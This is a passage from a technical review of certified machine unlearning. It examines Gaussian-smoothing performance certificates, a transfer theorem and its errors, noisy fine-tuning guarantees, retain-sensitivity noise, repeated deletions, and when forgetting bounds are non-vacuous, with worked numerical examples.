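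Neither version removes every ambiguity. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure of flatness that is unaffected by rescaling the weights, but notes that nonlinear reparameterizations can still change it. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats scale invariance as desirable but not essential, partly because rescaling is not the only way to change a large network's weights while keeping the same function.

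Noise that differs between layers is a neater solution. Wang and colleagues suggest it for another reason, namely that some layers are more sensitive to noise than others. If weight i receives noise with standard deviation σᵢ, the theorem still holds once each part of the shift is divided by its own σᵢ. For every shift with

√[(v₁/σ₁)² + … + (v_d/σ_d)²] ≤ ρ,

the level becomes q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ρ). If the analyst sets the noise in each layer in proportion to the typical size of its weights, rescaling a layer rescales its noise too, and the certificate stays the same. (Single units within a layer can also be rescaled, so this takes care of whole layers only.)

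The certified changes remain very small. The widest layers of a ResNet-18 have about 2.4 million weights each. Suppose the noise in such a layer has a tenth of the weights' typical size, so that its total length is a tenth of the layer's. With 1,000 copies and q = 0.9, ρ is at most 1.32, so a certified shift confined to that layer can be at most 0.009% of the layer's length, less than a thousandth of the noise's length. The noisy copies still lie in a distant shell, so a better choice of scale does not help establish the worst-case claim.

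### Using the noisy model itself

The theorem can cover deliberately chosen weights if the developer adds noise to them and runs the noisy model. Suppose customers can fine-tune an unlearned model on the developer's servers but never receive its weights. After each customer's training, the developer limits the change to distance η, adds Gaussian noise and answers queries with the resulting network. The customer chooses v before the noise is drawn, so the theorem applies. With probability at least q, the network in use scores no more than B on the forgotten data.

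The developer would have to prevent customers from trying repeatedly. With q = 0.9, each attempt may have a 10% chance of exceeding the bound, so the chance that at least one of 20 attempts exceeds it could be as high as 88%. The network must also remain useful with the noise added. To cover a shift of 0.4 with 1,000 copies, σ has to be at least 0.30. Wang and colleagues found that their noisy training converged quickly with noise up to 0.25 but failed to converge in a limited time at 0.3 and above. Bansal and colleagues used noise of up to 1 when training on the watermark photographs only, and accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped. They recovered some of that accuracy by starting with five passes of normal training.

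Adding noise before releasing the weights doesn't have the same effect, because the attacker then sees the noisy weights and can choose a shift to suit them. In the one-weight example, suppose the noise moves the delivered weight from 0 to 0.2. The attacker adds 0.3, reaches 0.5 and scores 1. The noise puts the weight in the window only 0.35% of the time, but within 0.5 of the window about 34% of the time.

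## Carrying the bound over to certified unlearning

A performance certificate applies to only one set of weights. Certified unlearning is random, so every run for the same request produces different weights, and certifying each result would require its own 1,000 noisy copies. Zhang and colleagues propose a theorem that extends a certificate computed once, around a single reference model, to the other models that certified unlearning might produce for that request. A request to forget different photographs changes the retain set, so it needs a new reference model. Whether this extension works depends on how certified unlearning produces its weights.

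### Noisy fine-tuning

The method of Koloskova and colleagues is a natural test case because it assumes nothing about the loss and so applies to ordinary neural networks. It works as follows:

1. Take the trained weights. If the whole weight vector is longer than a limit C₀, shrink it to length C₀. This is called clipping.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on some of the retain set, clip it to length C₁, and move the weights against it with step size γ.
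3. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T noisy steps.

To see why this hides the forget set, compare a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from the retrained model. After clipping, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. A clipped gradient has length at most C₁, so each step can widen the gap by at most 2γC₁, whatever the loss looks like. The noise therefore has to hide a gap of at most 2(C₀ + C₁γT), and it has T steps in which to do so. Koloskova and colleagues prove that the unlearning is (ε, ζ)-indistinguishable from its reference if

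s² = 9 ln(1/ζ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

As before, the reference is a retrained model put through the same steps. For ε = 1, ζ = 0.00001, T = 100 and C₀ = C₁γT = 1, the formula gives s ≈ 2.0.

Their proof bounds the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and then converts it into ε and ζ. If K = 2(C₀ + C₁γT)²/(Ts²), the best value of ε from the standard conversion is

K + 2√(K ln(1/ζ)).

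In the example this comes to 0.96, so the formula is correct there with a small margin. The theorem's stated condition, ε < 3 ln(1/ζ), allows values of ε up to 34.5 when ζ = 0.00001, which seems too generous. The conversion supports the formula only up to about 0.26 ln(1/ζ), or 3.0, and at ε = 5 the prescribed noise gives about 5.2. This does not affect the experiments, because Koloskova and colleagues computed their noise levels from the more exact bound.

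The noise per step falls as T grows, but the noise from different steps adds up. After 100 steps in the example, each weight has accumulated noise with a standard deviation of about 20, even though clipping had reduced the entire weight vector to length 1. A single step would need noise with a standard deviation of only 9.7. Using many steps gives training a chance to repair some of the damage along the way, but in this example it can't repair much because the 100 gradient steps together move the weights by at most 1.

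### What survives the noise

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method at ε = 1 and ζ = 0.00001 on very small networks, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random tenth of the data. After fewer than 100 noisy steps, they continued with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, which doesn't weaken the guarantee because it uses none of the forgotten data. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned network needed 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. To reach 30%, it needed 4 passes instead of 6.

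They also used a ResNet-18 pretrained on public ImageNet photographs. They froze its features and replaced the last layer with a small three-layer network, so only that network trained on the private data and had to unlearn it. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 passes for retraining.

In one CIFAR-10 run, the noisy phase brought accuracy down to almost zero. Koloskova and colleagues often add a regularisation term that shrinks the weights at every step, and in this run each step halved them. After 30 halvings, less than a billionth of the original weight vector was left, along with noise of 0.25 per weight. Accuracy nevertheless recovered quickly and overtook retraining within about one pass, which they attribute to useful information surviving from the original model.

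That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own guarantee, which covers any two starting points of length up to C₀, including a network with random weights. If unlearning from the trained model reaches some accuracy within 23 passes in 99% of runs, then at ε = 1 the same procedure started from random weights must do so in at least 97.3% of runs. So most of the reduction in passes must come from something other than the original training, perhaps the training schedule or the noisy steps.

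Dolgova and Stich (2026) develop this into a general argument in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. If noisy fine-tuning produced good models much faster than retraining, retraining could use it too, starting from random weights, and would be just as fast. They conclude that a guarantee for every possible starting point is stronger than unlearning requires.

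They also tested a larger network, the image transformer ViT-Tiny. Noisy fine-tuning reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. Their version adds noise to one block of weights at a time and replaces the worst-case gap 2C₀ with a measured distance between models trained with and without the forget set. When they deleted the dogs from CIFAR-10, their method reached 83.37% test accuracy in less than a minute, compared with 86.14% in 46 minutes for retraining.

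However, relying on a measured distance between the two models weakens the guarantee. The estimate comes from ten pairs of training runs, and the largest of ten distances has only a 65% chance of reaching the 90th percentile of all such distances. The certificate holds if the two models are as close as estimated, but ten pairs can't establish this with anything near the certainty implied by ζ = 0.00001.

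### The transfer theorem

Let θ̂ be one fixed reference model, around which an analyst has computed a certificate. Let θ be the random outcome of the reference procedure and θ′ the random outcome of unlearning, and suppose that the two are (ε, ζ)-indistinguishable. According to Zhang and colleagues, the certificate around θ̂ then also applies around θ′ with probability at least

max{0, e^(−ε) · (Pr[‖θ − θ̂‖₂ ≤ η] − ζ)}.

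(Their statement uses θ̂ for the fixed model and also for the random one. The proof only makes sense if these are different objects.)

The proof is short. Let S be the ball of radius η around θ̂:

1. By indistinguishability, Pr[θ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[θ′ ∈ S] + ζ.
2. Rearranging gives Pr[θ′ ∈ S] ≥ e^(−ε) · (Pr[θ ∈ S] − ζ).
3. If θ′ lies in the ball, it is a permitted shift of θ̂, so the certificate around θ̂ covers noise centred on θ′.

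The first inequality in their printed proof has e^(−ε) where it should have e^ε. With the printed sign and ζ = 0, letting S be the whole weight space would give 1 ≤ e^(−ε), which is false for any positive ε. The next line has the correct sign, so this is only a misprint.

A more serious slip concerns the radius. The theorem is meant to cover an unlearned model that someone has shifted by a further vector v of length up to η. But θ′ may already be η away from θ̂, so the shifted model can be 2η away, and the certificate covers only η. The remedy is to use separate radii. If r is the permitted distance between θ′ and θ̂, and η the permitted shift afterwards, the certificate needs the level

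q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + (r + η)/σ).

With q = 0.9 and r = η = σ, the analyst has to certify a distance of 2σ, which raises the minimum number of noisy copies from 407 to about 9,000.

The guaranteed probability is also needlessly low. Even if every reference model fell inside the ball, it could not exceed e^(−ε), which is 37% for ε = 1 and 0.7% for ε = 5. Applying indistinguishability to the weight vectors outside the ball gives a better result:

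Pr[θ′ ∈ S] ≥ 1 − e^ε · Pr[θ ∉ S] − ζ.

An analyst can use whichever of the two bounds is larger. The table takes ζ = 0.00001.

| ε | Reference models inside the ball | Guarantee as published | Guarantee from outside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 89.6% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 99% | 36.4% | 97.3% |
| 1 | 70% | 25.8% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.7% | none |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 85.2% |

These figures are the chance that the certificate applies to the unlearned model. With q = 0.9, ε = 1 and 99% of reference models inside the ball, one noisy copy of a newly unlearned model has about an 88% chance of staying within the bound.

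### Independent runs end up far apart

With these repairs the theorem is sound, but for large networks a reference model is practically never within r of another one.

Suppose unlearning adds noise with s = 0.01 to 11 million weights in its last step. Two runs draw this noise independently, so the difference between them in each weight has a standard deviation of at least 0.01 × √2. Over all the weights this adds up to a distance of about

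0.01 × √(2 × 11,000,000) ≈ 47.

The last step alone contributes that much, even if the two runs were identical until then. The probability that they end within distance 1 of each other is about 10 to the power of minus 16 million. This is far below ζ, so the expression inside the theorem's maximum is negative and the guaranteed probability is zero. The repaired version also gives zero.

Choosing a better reference model hardly helps. Even if the analyst could centre the certificate on the average outcome, which has no noise of its own, the distance would only fall from 47 to 33. Ordinary fine-tuning after the noisy steps might bring separate runs closer together, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained separately on identical data also ended about 33 apart.

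Using a larger ball does not solve the problem either. With 1,000 copies and q = 0.9, a certificate reaches 1.32σ, so covering a distance of 47 takes smoothing noise of about 35 per weight. This is about 3,500 times the unlearning noise, and no ordinary network would still work with that much noise added. The small CIFAR-10 network of Koloskova and colleagues would need less. It has 20,000 weights, and at their lowest noise level, 0.0125, the last step puts two runs about 2.5 apart, which requires smoothing noise of about 1.9. But at the level they used more often, about 0.25, the distance is about 50, similar to the 47 above.

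The theorem's two conditions conflict, because the noise that makes two models indistinguishable also ensures that they are not close. If Gaussian noise is added once to hide a gap of length Δ between the models, the standard formula at ε = 1 and ζ = 0.00001 requires a standard deviation of s ≈ 4.8Δ in every weight. With 11 million weights, this noise puts two runs more than 20,000Δ apart.

A simpler objection is that a developer who has both the reference model and the unlearned model can calculate the distance between their weights. If the distance is at most r, the original theorem applies directly, without relying on indistinguishability or losing any probability. If it is more than r, the certificate doesn't transfer to that model, however high the probability was beforehand.

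### Comparing scores instead of weights

Indistinguishability can do more than this if the analyst leaves out distance altogether and applies the definition directly to residual performance. For any level t,

Pr[A(θ′) > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(θ) > t] + ζ.

If 1% of retrained models score above t on the forgotten trucks, then at ε = 1 at most 2.7% of unlearned models do. This bound doesn't depend on a radius or the number of weights. For noisy fine-tuning, "retrained" again includes the noisy steps. Dolgova and Stich use a similar inequality, with 2ζ in place of ζ, to argue that an untrained starting point must do about as well as a trained one.

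The bound also survives the addition of smoothing noise. For any fixed draw κ and any shift v chosen without seeing the two models, the weight vectors w with A(w + v + κ) > t form another set S. Averaging over κ gives

Pr[A(θ′ + v + κ) > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(θ + v + κ) > t] + ζ.

The same reasoning extends to attacks. Let F be any procedure that takes a model's weights and returns new ones, such as recovery fine-tuning on the forgotten photographs. If F succeeds against 1% of retrained models, it succeeds against at most 2.7% of unlearned ones. S can also be the set of models for which the best score within distance r, M(r), is above t. This route therefore covers deliberately chosen weights, which the performance certificate doesn't, as well as attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, it only guarantees that an attack is not much more likely to work on an unlearned model than on one that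 never saw the forget set.

The attacker must also work from the unlearned model alone, because someone who kept a copy of the original network already has a good truck classifier.

The inequality weakens quickly as ε grows, because the factor e^ε grows exponentially. At ε = 5 the factor is 148, so a 1% chance that a retrained model exceeds t gives a limit of 148% for an unlearned one, which excludes nothing. The inequality is informative at this ε only if retrained models exceed t less than 0.67% of the time.

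Applying the bound requires knowing the distribution of retrained models' scores, not just one model's score. To show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of retrained models score above t, an analyst has to train 459 of them and find none above it. Limiting the chance that an unlearned model scores above t to 10% takes 123 retrained models at ε = 1, but about 6,800 at ε = 5. A developer who can retrain hundreds of times could deliver one of the retrained models instead.

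For noisy fine-tuning, the analyst can avoid a full retraining for each reference run. The guarantee of Koloskova and colleagues holds for any starting point, so each run can start from random weights and then apply the same noisy steps and the same ordinary fine-tuning. This is not possible with Dolgova and Stich's version, which covers only starting points as close together as a trained model and its retrained counterpart.

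The inequality is most valuable for unknown attacks and for promises about models that a developer has not yet produced. Someone who already has the unlearned model can measure its current score and compute a certificate around it without the inequality. If the attack is known, running it on the delivered weights is also more informative than a bound of 2.7% on all possible runs.

### A sharper comparison for Gaussian noise

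Part of the loss comes from describing Gaussian noise with the two numbers ε and ζ. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, propose a definition that fits it exactly. Imagine an adversary who sees a model and has to decide whether it came from retraining or from unlearning. The two procedures are Gaussian certifiable with parameter μ if this is at least as hard as deciding, from a single number, whether it came from a Gaussian with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. (They write ε for this parameter, but its scale is different from that of the ε above.)

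For residual performance, the definition implies

Pr[A(θ′) > t] ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Pr[A(θ) > t]) + μ).

This is the formula behind the performance certificate, with μ in place of η/σ, and it comes from the same Neyman–Pearson argument about half-spaces. If μ = 1 and 1% of retrained models exceed t, at most 9.2% of unlearned models do. In the older terms, μ = 1 corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4 at ζ = 0.00001. With these values of ε and ζ, the direct inequality gives a bound of about 80% for the same mechanism and noise.

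When unlearning adds Gaussian noise once, at the end, μ is the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights before noise is added, divided by s. The formula doesn't include the number of weights. It avoids the transfer theorem's problem because it uses the distance between the centres of the noise rather than between two noisy draws. The bound also takes less computation if retraining without noise always gives the same weights, as it does for many convex problems. The analyst then retrains once, adds noise with standard deviation s to 1,000 copies of the weights and scores them. The unlearning noise in effect serves as the smoothing noise, so for μ = 1 and q = 0.9 the fourth-highest score is a bound for the unlearned model, as in the earlier calculation for η = σ.

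Pandey and colleagues analyse unlearning by a single Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the retrained weights from the original ones. They allow the number of weights to grow in proportion to the number of training examples, which breaks the assumptions of earlier proofs. One step followed by Gaussian noise is enough to guarantee unlearning with a vanishing loss of accuracy, provided the number of deleted records grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of training examples. An earlier analysis, which used a different definition, concluded that deleting even one record takes at least two steps.

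In Pandey and colleagues' experiments, the choice of definition made little difference on handwritten digits (784 weights, 1,200 examples). On film reviews (3,161 weights, 1,579 examples), Gaussian certification needed less noise than the older definition and kept performance closer to the retrained model's. The theory requires a convex loss, and in their conference slides they list non-convex losses, which neural networks have, among the directions for future work.

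### Fitting the noise to the retained data

Many certified methods also add more noise than unlearning needs, because they calculate the noise as differential privacy does. Differential privacy requires enough noise to hide a record in any possible dataset. Unlearning compares two procedures that share a retain set, so the noise only has to hide what the forget set could have changed for that retain set. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, call the largest such change the *retain sensitivity*.

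The median salary in a company illustrates the difference. Suppose salaries can range from 0 to 1,000,000. In the worst dataset, just over half of them are 0 and the rest are 1,000,000, so adding one record can move the median by 500,000. If the retained salaries near the median are 100 apart, adding one record can move it by at most 50. Noise fitted to the retain set can then be 10,000 times smaller than noise fitted to the worst dataset.

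With RS for the retain sensitivity, Heinzler and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise with

s = (RS/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/ζ))

is enough for ε and ζ below 1. They also argue that a Gaussian mechanism can't do with much less if it has to cover every forget set of a given size. For convex losses, the saving depends on curvature. When the retained data make the loss ten times as steeply curved as the worst case allows, ordinary training needs a tenth of the noise and a Newton update needs a thousandth. In their tests on handwritten digits with weak regularisation, worst-case noise left the classifiers guessing almost at random, while noise fitted to the retain set brought them close to retrained accuracy.

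A reduction on this scale would matter even for the transfer theorem. If the smoothing noise were no larger than the 0.01 in the earlier example, the unlearning noise would have to fall about 3,500-fold before two runs with 11 million weights counted as close. A Newton update would achieve this if the curvature were 16 times the worst case. But the result applies to losses that curve upwards everywhere, and Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to estimate retain sensitivity efficiently for large models.

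Fitted noise can also reveal information. Its level depends on the retained data, so the guarantee doesn't protect the people whose records stay. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) fits the noise to the deleted record instead. Anyone who learns the noise level then learns how strongly that record influenced training, though not whether it was in the training data. Rounding the level up to one of a few fixed values reveals less but adds some noise.

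### Repeated deletions

Deletion requests keep arriving, and an observer may collect every model the developer releases. Together, the models can reveal more than any one of them, so a separate guarantee for each is too weak. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, therefore certify the whole sequence of releases. They use Gaussian certifiability, under which a sequence of releases with parameters μ₁, μ₂ and so on has the parameter √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

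If every release has fresh, independent noise, an observer can combine the releases and average much of the noise away, so each release needs more noise. Kuang and Xia instead keep the noise from the previous release and add a small new amount, which makes the noise a random walk. The new noise only has to hide how much the update's error has changed since the last release.

Suppose the gap between the approximate and the retrained model grows by d with each of ten deletions, always in the same direction, and the whole sequence must have parameter μ. A single release after the tenth deletion would need noise with variance 100d²/μ². Releasing all ten models with independent noise requires variance 385d²/μ² for each model. With the random walk, each release adds noise with variance 10d²/μ², so the total variance reaches 100d²/μ² only at the tenth model, which therefore needs no more noise than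 if it were the only one released.

For Newton updates with up to M deleted records, Kuang and Xia prove that the random walk asymptotically matches the worst-case variance of a single release, while independent noise needs a variance larger by a factor of order M. Both results use bounds that depend only on how many records have been deleted. "Minimax" in their title means that a mechanism has the smallest possible worst-case noise variance. They prove that several versions of the random walk achieve this among mechanisms that fix their noise levels in advance. Another version adapts to the deleted records and can beat all of those mechanisms on some deletion sequences.

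When a guarantee covers the whole sequence of released models, the Gaussian inequality also bounds the probability that at least one unlearned model scores above t on the forgotten data. The bound depends on the probability of the same event under repeated retraining with the same noise rule. Kuang and Xia prove their results for models that predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, such as logistic regression, with the number of weights fixed as the dataset grows.

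## When a bound on forgotten performance is non-vacuous

A bound is *vacuous* if it rules out no possible result. For example, a certificate that a model classifies at most 100% of the forgotten truck images correctly holds for every network, including one that has forgotten nothing. A *non-vacuous* bound rules out some results, though possibly very few. With 5,000 forgotten truck images, a certificate of 99.9% still allows 4,995 correct answers. Zhang and colleagues call their bound on unlearned models non-vacuous, but the word can mean several things.

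### Bounds below 100% error

The term "non-vacuous" comes from learning theory, where researchers try to bound a network's error on new data using its error on the training data. Many classical bounds rely on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy note that for neural networks this number is usually at least as large as the number of weights. Such a bound stays above 100% error, and so is vacuous, until there are about as many training examples as weights. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has about 220 weights per training example. Dziugaite and Roy also tried bounds based on the magnitude of the weights, and these were vacuous for networks trained in the usual way.

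They got the error bound below 100% by replacing the trained network with a random one, drawn from a Gaussian in weight space, and bounding the average error of such draws. By adjusting the Gaussian to make the bound as low as possible, they obtained what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples.

Researchers call this a PAC-Bayes bound. Wang and colleagues derive one for the noisy networks behind their certificates. Given N examples, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of examples,

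mean accuracy on new data ≥ mean accuracy on the examples − √[(K + ln(N/α)) / (2(N − 1))].

Both means are over the noise. K measures how far the Gaussian around θ is from a reference distribution that someone fixed before seeing the examples. If the reference is a Gaussian with the same σ centred on zero, K = ‖θ‖₂²/(2σ²). (The published corollary has twice this value, which is valid but gives a weaker bound.)

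Suppose N is 10,000, α is 0.01 and the weight vector has length 100, roughly that of a new ResNet-18. At σ = 0.25 the subtracted term is 200 percentage points, so the bound is −100% even for a network with perfect scores. At σ = 0.8 the term shrinks to 63 points, but this helps only if the network still works with that much noise.

Wang and colleagues could have avoided most of this penalty because they apply the formula to test photographs. A surrogate that never trained on those photographs can itself be the centre of the reference distribution, which makes K zero and leaves a subtracted term of only 2.6 points. The full penalty matters when the examples are the network's own training data, as they were for Dziugaite and Roy.

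A PAC-Bayes bound can't replace the performance certificate, although both use Gaussian noise in the weights. The PAC-Bayes bound limits only the average accuracy across draws of the noise, and an average of 2% allows one network in fifty to score 100%. It also extends a result from a sample of photographs to the population they came from, while the certificate extends a result from one noise centre to others nearby. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their corollary bounds the mean, not the quantile. The corollary also bounds accuracy from below, although exchanging right and wrong answers would give an upper bound.

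### Five tests for a forgetting bound

In learning theory, an error bound below 100% can still be uninformative. With ten equally common classes, guessing has an error rate of 90%, so an error bound of 95% doesn't show that a network has learned anything. A bound on forgotten performance can be informative in five respects, and may be informative in only some of them.

1. *It lies below 100%.* A ResNet-18 that has memorised a random tenth of CIFAR-10 scores 100% on it. With very weak smoothing noise, so do its noisy copies, and the certificate is 100%. If unlearning lowers the certificate to 99%, it is formally non-vacuous.

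2. *It lies below the score before unlearning.* One of Zhang and colleagues' networks recognised only 9.90% of clean test airplanes before it unlearned the class, because it had trained on altered ones. A certificate of 12% would look excellent, but it would be consistent with unlearning having changed nothing.

3. *It lies close to the retrained model's score.* On a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the retrained ResNet-18 scored 94.28%. A certificate of 95% is about as low as faithful unlearning allows. One of 60% would mean that the noisy copies do far worse than a model that never saw the photographs.

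4. *It holds with a useful probability.* In the truck network with its constant 2.29σ below the threshold, the median score stays at 0% for every shift up to 2.29σ. Sampling error aside, a certificate of 0% at q = 0.5 is correct for that radius. But if the constant rises by the full 2.29σ, half of the noisy copies score 97%.

5. *Its radius covers changes that matter in practice.* With σ = 0.01, 1,000 copies and q = 0.9, the largest radius is about a thirtieth of the 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues allowed in their recovery experiments. (Even a radius of 0.4 would not cover weights that an attacker chooses.)

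### The retrained model's score as a floor

The retrained model's score depends heavily on which photographs the developer removes and which ones the analyst tests. In one series of experiments, Zhang and colleagues altered nine tenths of the photographs in each class, then made the network forget either the altered or the clean part of a class. The last row of the table comes from the separate experiment in which they altered every airplane photograph in the training set and made the network forget the whole class.

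| Airplanes removed | Photographs tested | Before unlearning | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered nine tenths | The same altered photographs | 100% | 8.79% |
| Altered nine tenths | Clean versions of them | 76.99% | 72.70% |
| Clean tenth | The same clean photographs | 100% | 7.11% |
| Whole class, all altered | Clean versions of them | 9.80% | 0% |

In the second row, retraining lowers the score by only about four points. The retained tenth of clean airplanes is evidently enough to teach the network what airplanes look like. A certificate of 20% on these photographs would be about 50 points below the retrained model's score. It would suggest that the network had lost something it was entitled to know from the retained data. (The 72.70% may be a misprint. An appendix repeats these accuracies as a simple membership test, and the retrained figures agree for the other seven classes,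 but for airplanes the second figure is 67.21%.)

One of their unlearned networks went too far in this way. The stronger of two settings for influence functions reduced its accuracy on the clean versions to 25.11%, but the network still recognised 72.86% of the altered photographs it was supposed to forget. An upper bound computed only on the clean versions could make this unlearning look thorough.

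Zhang and colleagues count forgetting as successful if the model scores no higher than the retrained model on the target data and its accuracy elsewhere stays close to the retrained model's. An upper bound is enough to check the condition on the target data. Showing that the photographs' influence has been erased also requires a lower bound near the retrained score, to rule out a model that has forgotten too much.

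Sometimes a certified bound can't be both below the original network's score and at least as high as the retrained network's. When the altered cat images were removed, the retrained network scored 58.67% on their clean versions and the original network scored 58.15%, so any bound below the original network's score would also be below the retrained network's.

A developer who uses approximate unlearning to avoid retraining won't have a retrained score to compare with. For a random subset of photographs, accuracy on test photographs is a good substitute, since that accuracy and the retrained score differed by only half a point for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For a whole class whose label disappears, the retrained score is 0%. A language model's knowledge of a subject that other documents also discuss has no such substitute. If a retrained model exists, the fairest comparison is a certificate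 computed around it with the same settings, because smoothing noise lowers its score too.

### Damage that looks like forgetting

Strong enough Gaussian noise in the weights reduces any network to chance accuracy, regardless of what it had learned. Chance is about 10% on a test set with equal numbers of images from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A certified accuracy bound near 10% may therefore result from the noise rather than from unlearning.

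In Wang and colleagues' results for a surrogate trained with weight noise of 0.10, stronger smoothing noise lowered the certificate. The certificate was 17.26% when the smoothing noise and radius were both 0.10, but 12.60% when both were 1.00. A larger radius can't make the best available network worse, so the drop must come from the stronger noise. At a radius of almost zero, doubling the noise from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered the certificate from 14.57% to 10.41%. Wang and colleagues also observed that far fewer noisy copies outperformed the surrogate when σ was too large.

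The score that suggests damage depends on the task. Wang and colleagues certified a text classifier, trained on altered film reviews, at 61% for a radius of 1. The reviews are either positive or negative, so guessing gives about 50%. If the target is a single class, a damaged network may give that label to every photograph or to none, so damage can raise or lower the certificate.

Unlearning can badly damage a network even without smoothing noise. At the stronger setting, gradient ascent reduced the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' network to 0% on dogs, but also from 97.55% to 10% on ships and trucks. Influence functions reduced both scores to 0%. Zhang and colleagues excluded such networks from their membership results because of the damage. An ordinary accuracy test on the retained classes can detect this damage, but not damage from smoothing noise, because the delivered network doesn't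 contain that noise.

An image classifier can get a certificate for a photograph that an attacker has already altered, in which case the certificate applies to the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues warn that users may still take it as a sign of security. Readers may likewise mistake a low forgetting bound for a sign of security if they don't know what the noise did to the rest of the network.

### Two controls

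One way to check for damage is to compute the same certificate for the network before unlearning, with the same test data, σ, η, q and number of copies. If the original network also gets about 10%, the noise alone is enough to explain the result.

The certificate for the original can be high even when noise has destroyed the ability in most of its copies. With 1,000 copies, q = 0.9 and η = σ, the certificate is the fourth-highest score, so four good copies are enough to make it high, whatever the other 996 score. The analyst should also compute a lower bound for the original, to check whether nearly all of its noisy copies still have the ability.

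The second control is a lower bound on the unlearned network's performance on the retained data, at the same σ and η. In the same example, the bound at the corrected level, 1 − q̄, is the fourth-lowest of the 1,000 scores. This control can use the same copies as the certificate, so the only extra work is scoring them on a second dataset.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues pair an upper bound on performance on the forget set with a lower bound on performance on the retain set, both computed around the network before unlearning. They suggest that a network is better suited to unlearning if the first bound is low and the second is high. Such a network would be unusual, because adding random noise to its weights would be enough to make it forget. The same pair of bounds is more useful around the unlearned network, because the developer wants that network to score low on the forgotten data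 and high on the retained data.

The analyst can also combine the two conditions in one certificate, because the theorem's proof works for any set of weight vectors. For example, the set can be all those that score at most 15% on the forgotten data and at least 85% on the retained data. If the analyst fixes these limits in advance and 997 of 1,000 copies meet both, the certified radius for q = 0.9 is about 1.04σ, the same as when 997 copies meet a single limit. Wrecked copies fail the retained-data limit, so damage can't improve this certificate.

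Another check needs no sampling. Let D be the distance between the original weights and the unlearned ones. If D is at most η, the original network is one of the centres that the certificate covers, so a low certificate implies that most noisy copies of the original also score badly. The original network is known to have the ability, so the noise must have destroyed it in those copies, and the low certificate is evidence of that damage.

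Passing the first control convincingly requires a larger distance. Suppose that around every centre within η of the unlearned weights, at least a fraction q of noisy copies score low, and that around every centre within η of the original weights, at least a fraction q score high. Both statements can be true only if

D ≥ 2η + 2σ · Φ⁻¹(q).

To see why, we can move each noise centre η towards the other, leaving them D − 2η apart. The share of low-scoring copies must still rise from at most 1 − q at one centre to at least q at the other. By the half-space argument, the centres must therefore be at least 2σ · Φ⁻¹(q) apart.

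For q = 0.9 and 1,000 copies, a radius of 0.4 requires σ of at least 0.30, so D must be at least about 1.6. An unlearning method that moves the weights less than this can't pass the first control at that radius, however well it works. The developer can calculate D from the two sets of weights before making any noisy copies.

### An invented example

Suppose a network with ten outputs has learned to sort photographs into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 9. A developer wants the network to unlearn the digits. A network retrained on the photographs alone gets about 10% of the digits right, by chance.

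Network A and network B give identical answers to every image, before and after unlearning. The only difference is that B's convolutional weights are a hundredth the size of A's, which batch normalisation allows. An analyst certifies both networks with σ = η = 0.005, q = 0.9 and 1,000 copies. The figures are invented.

| Measurement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Digits before unlearning, no noise | 98% | 98% |
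| Digits after unlearning, no noise | 10% | 10% |
| Photographs after unlearning, no noise | 93% | 93% |
| Certificate on digits after unlearning | 14% | 12% |
| Certificate on digits before unlearning | 97% | 13% |
| Lower bound on digits before unlearning | 88% | 8% |
| Lower bound on photographs after unlearning | 85% | 9% |

B's slightly lower certificate after unlearning is not evidence that it forgot more thoroughly than A, because its certificate was already 13% before unlearning, when it recognised 98% of the digits. The bound of 9% on photographs confirms that the noise wrecks B. Before unlearning, the same noise leaves A's ability to recognise both digits and photographs largely intact, so A's certificate of 14% after unlearning is evidence that random changes of this size don't bring the digits back.

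Failing the controls means only that B's certificate is no evidence either way about whether B retains what it learned about the digits. Without noise, B behaves exactly like A. The analyst could get a useful certificate for B by scaling the noise to the size of the weights.

A's certified bound is far below the score before unlearning and close to the retrained score, and it holds for nine noisy networks in ten. But its radius of 0.005 is an eightieth of the 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues allowed for recovery. Extending the radius to 0.4 with 1,000 copies would take noise sixty times as strong, which would probably wreck A as well.

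### Is the published bound non-vacuous?

Zhang and colleagues call their bound "non-vacuous" twice without defining the term. They are right in the minimal sense that the theorem can produce bounds well below 100%, as Wang and colleagues' certificates of 10% to 16% show for networks trained on altered data. The upper bound also holds for a single noisy network with whatever probability q the analyst chooses, provided there are enough copies to avoid abstention.

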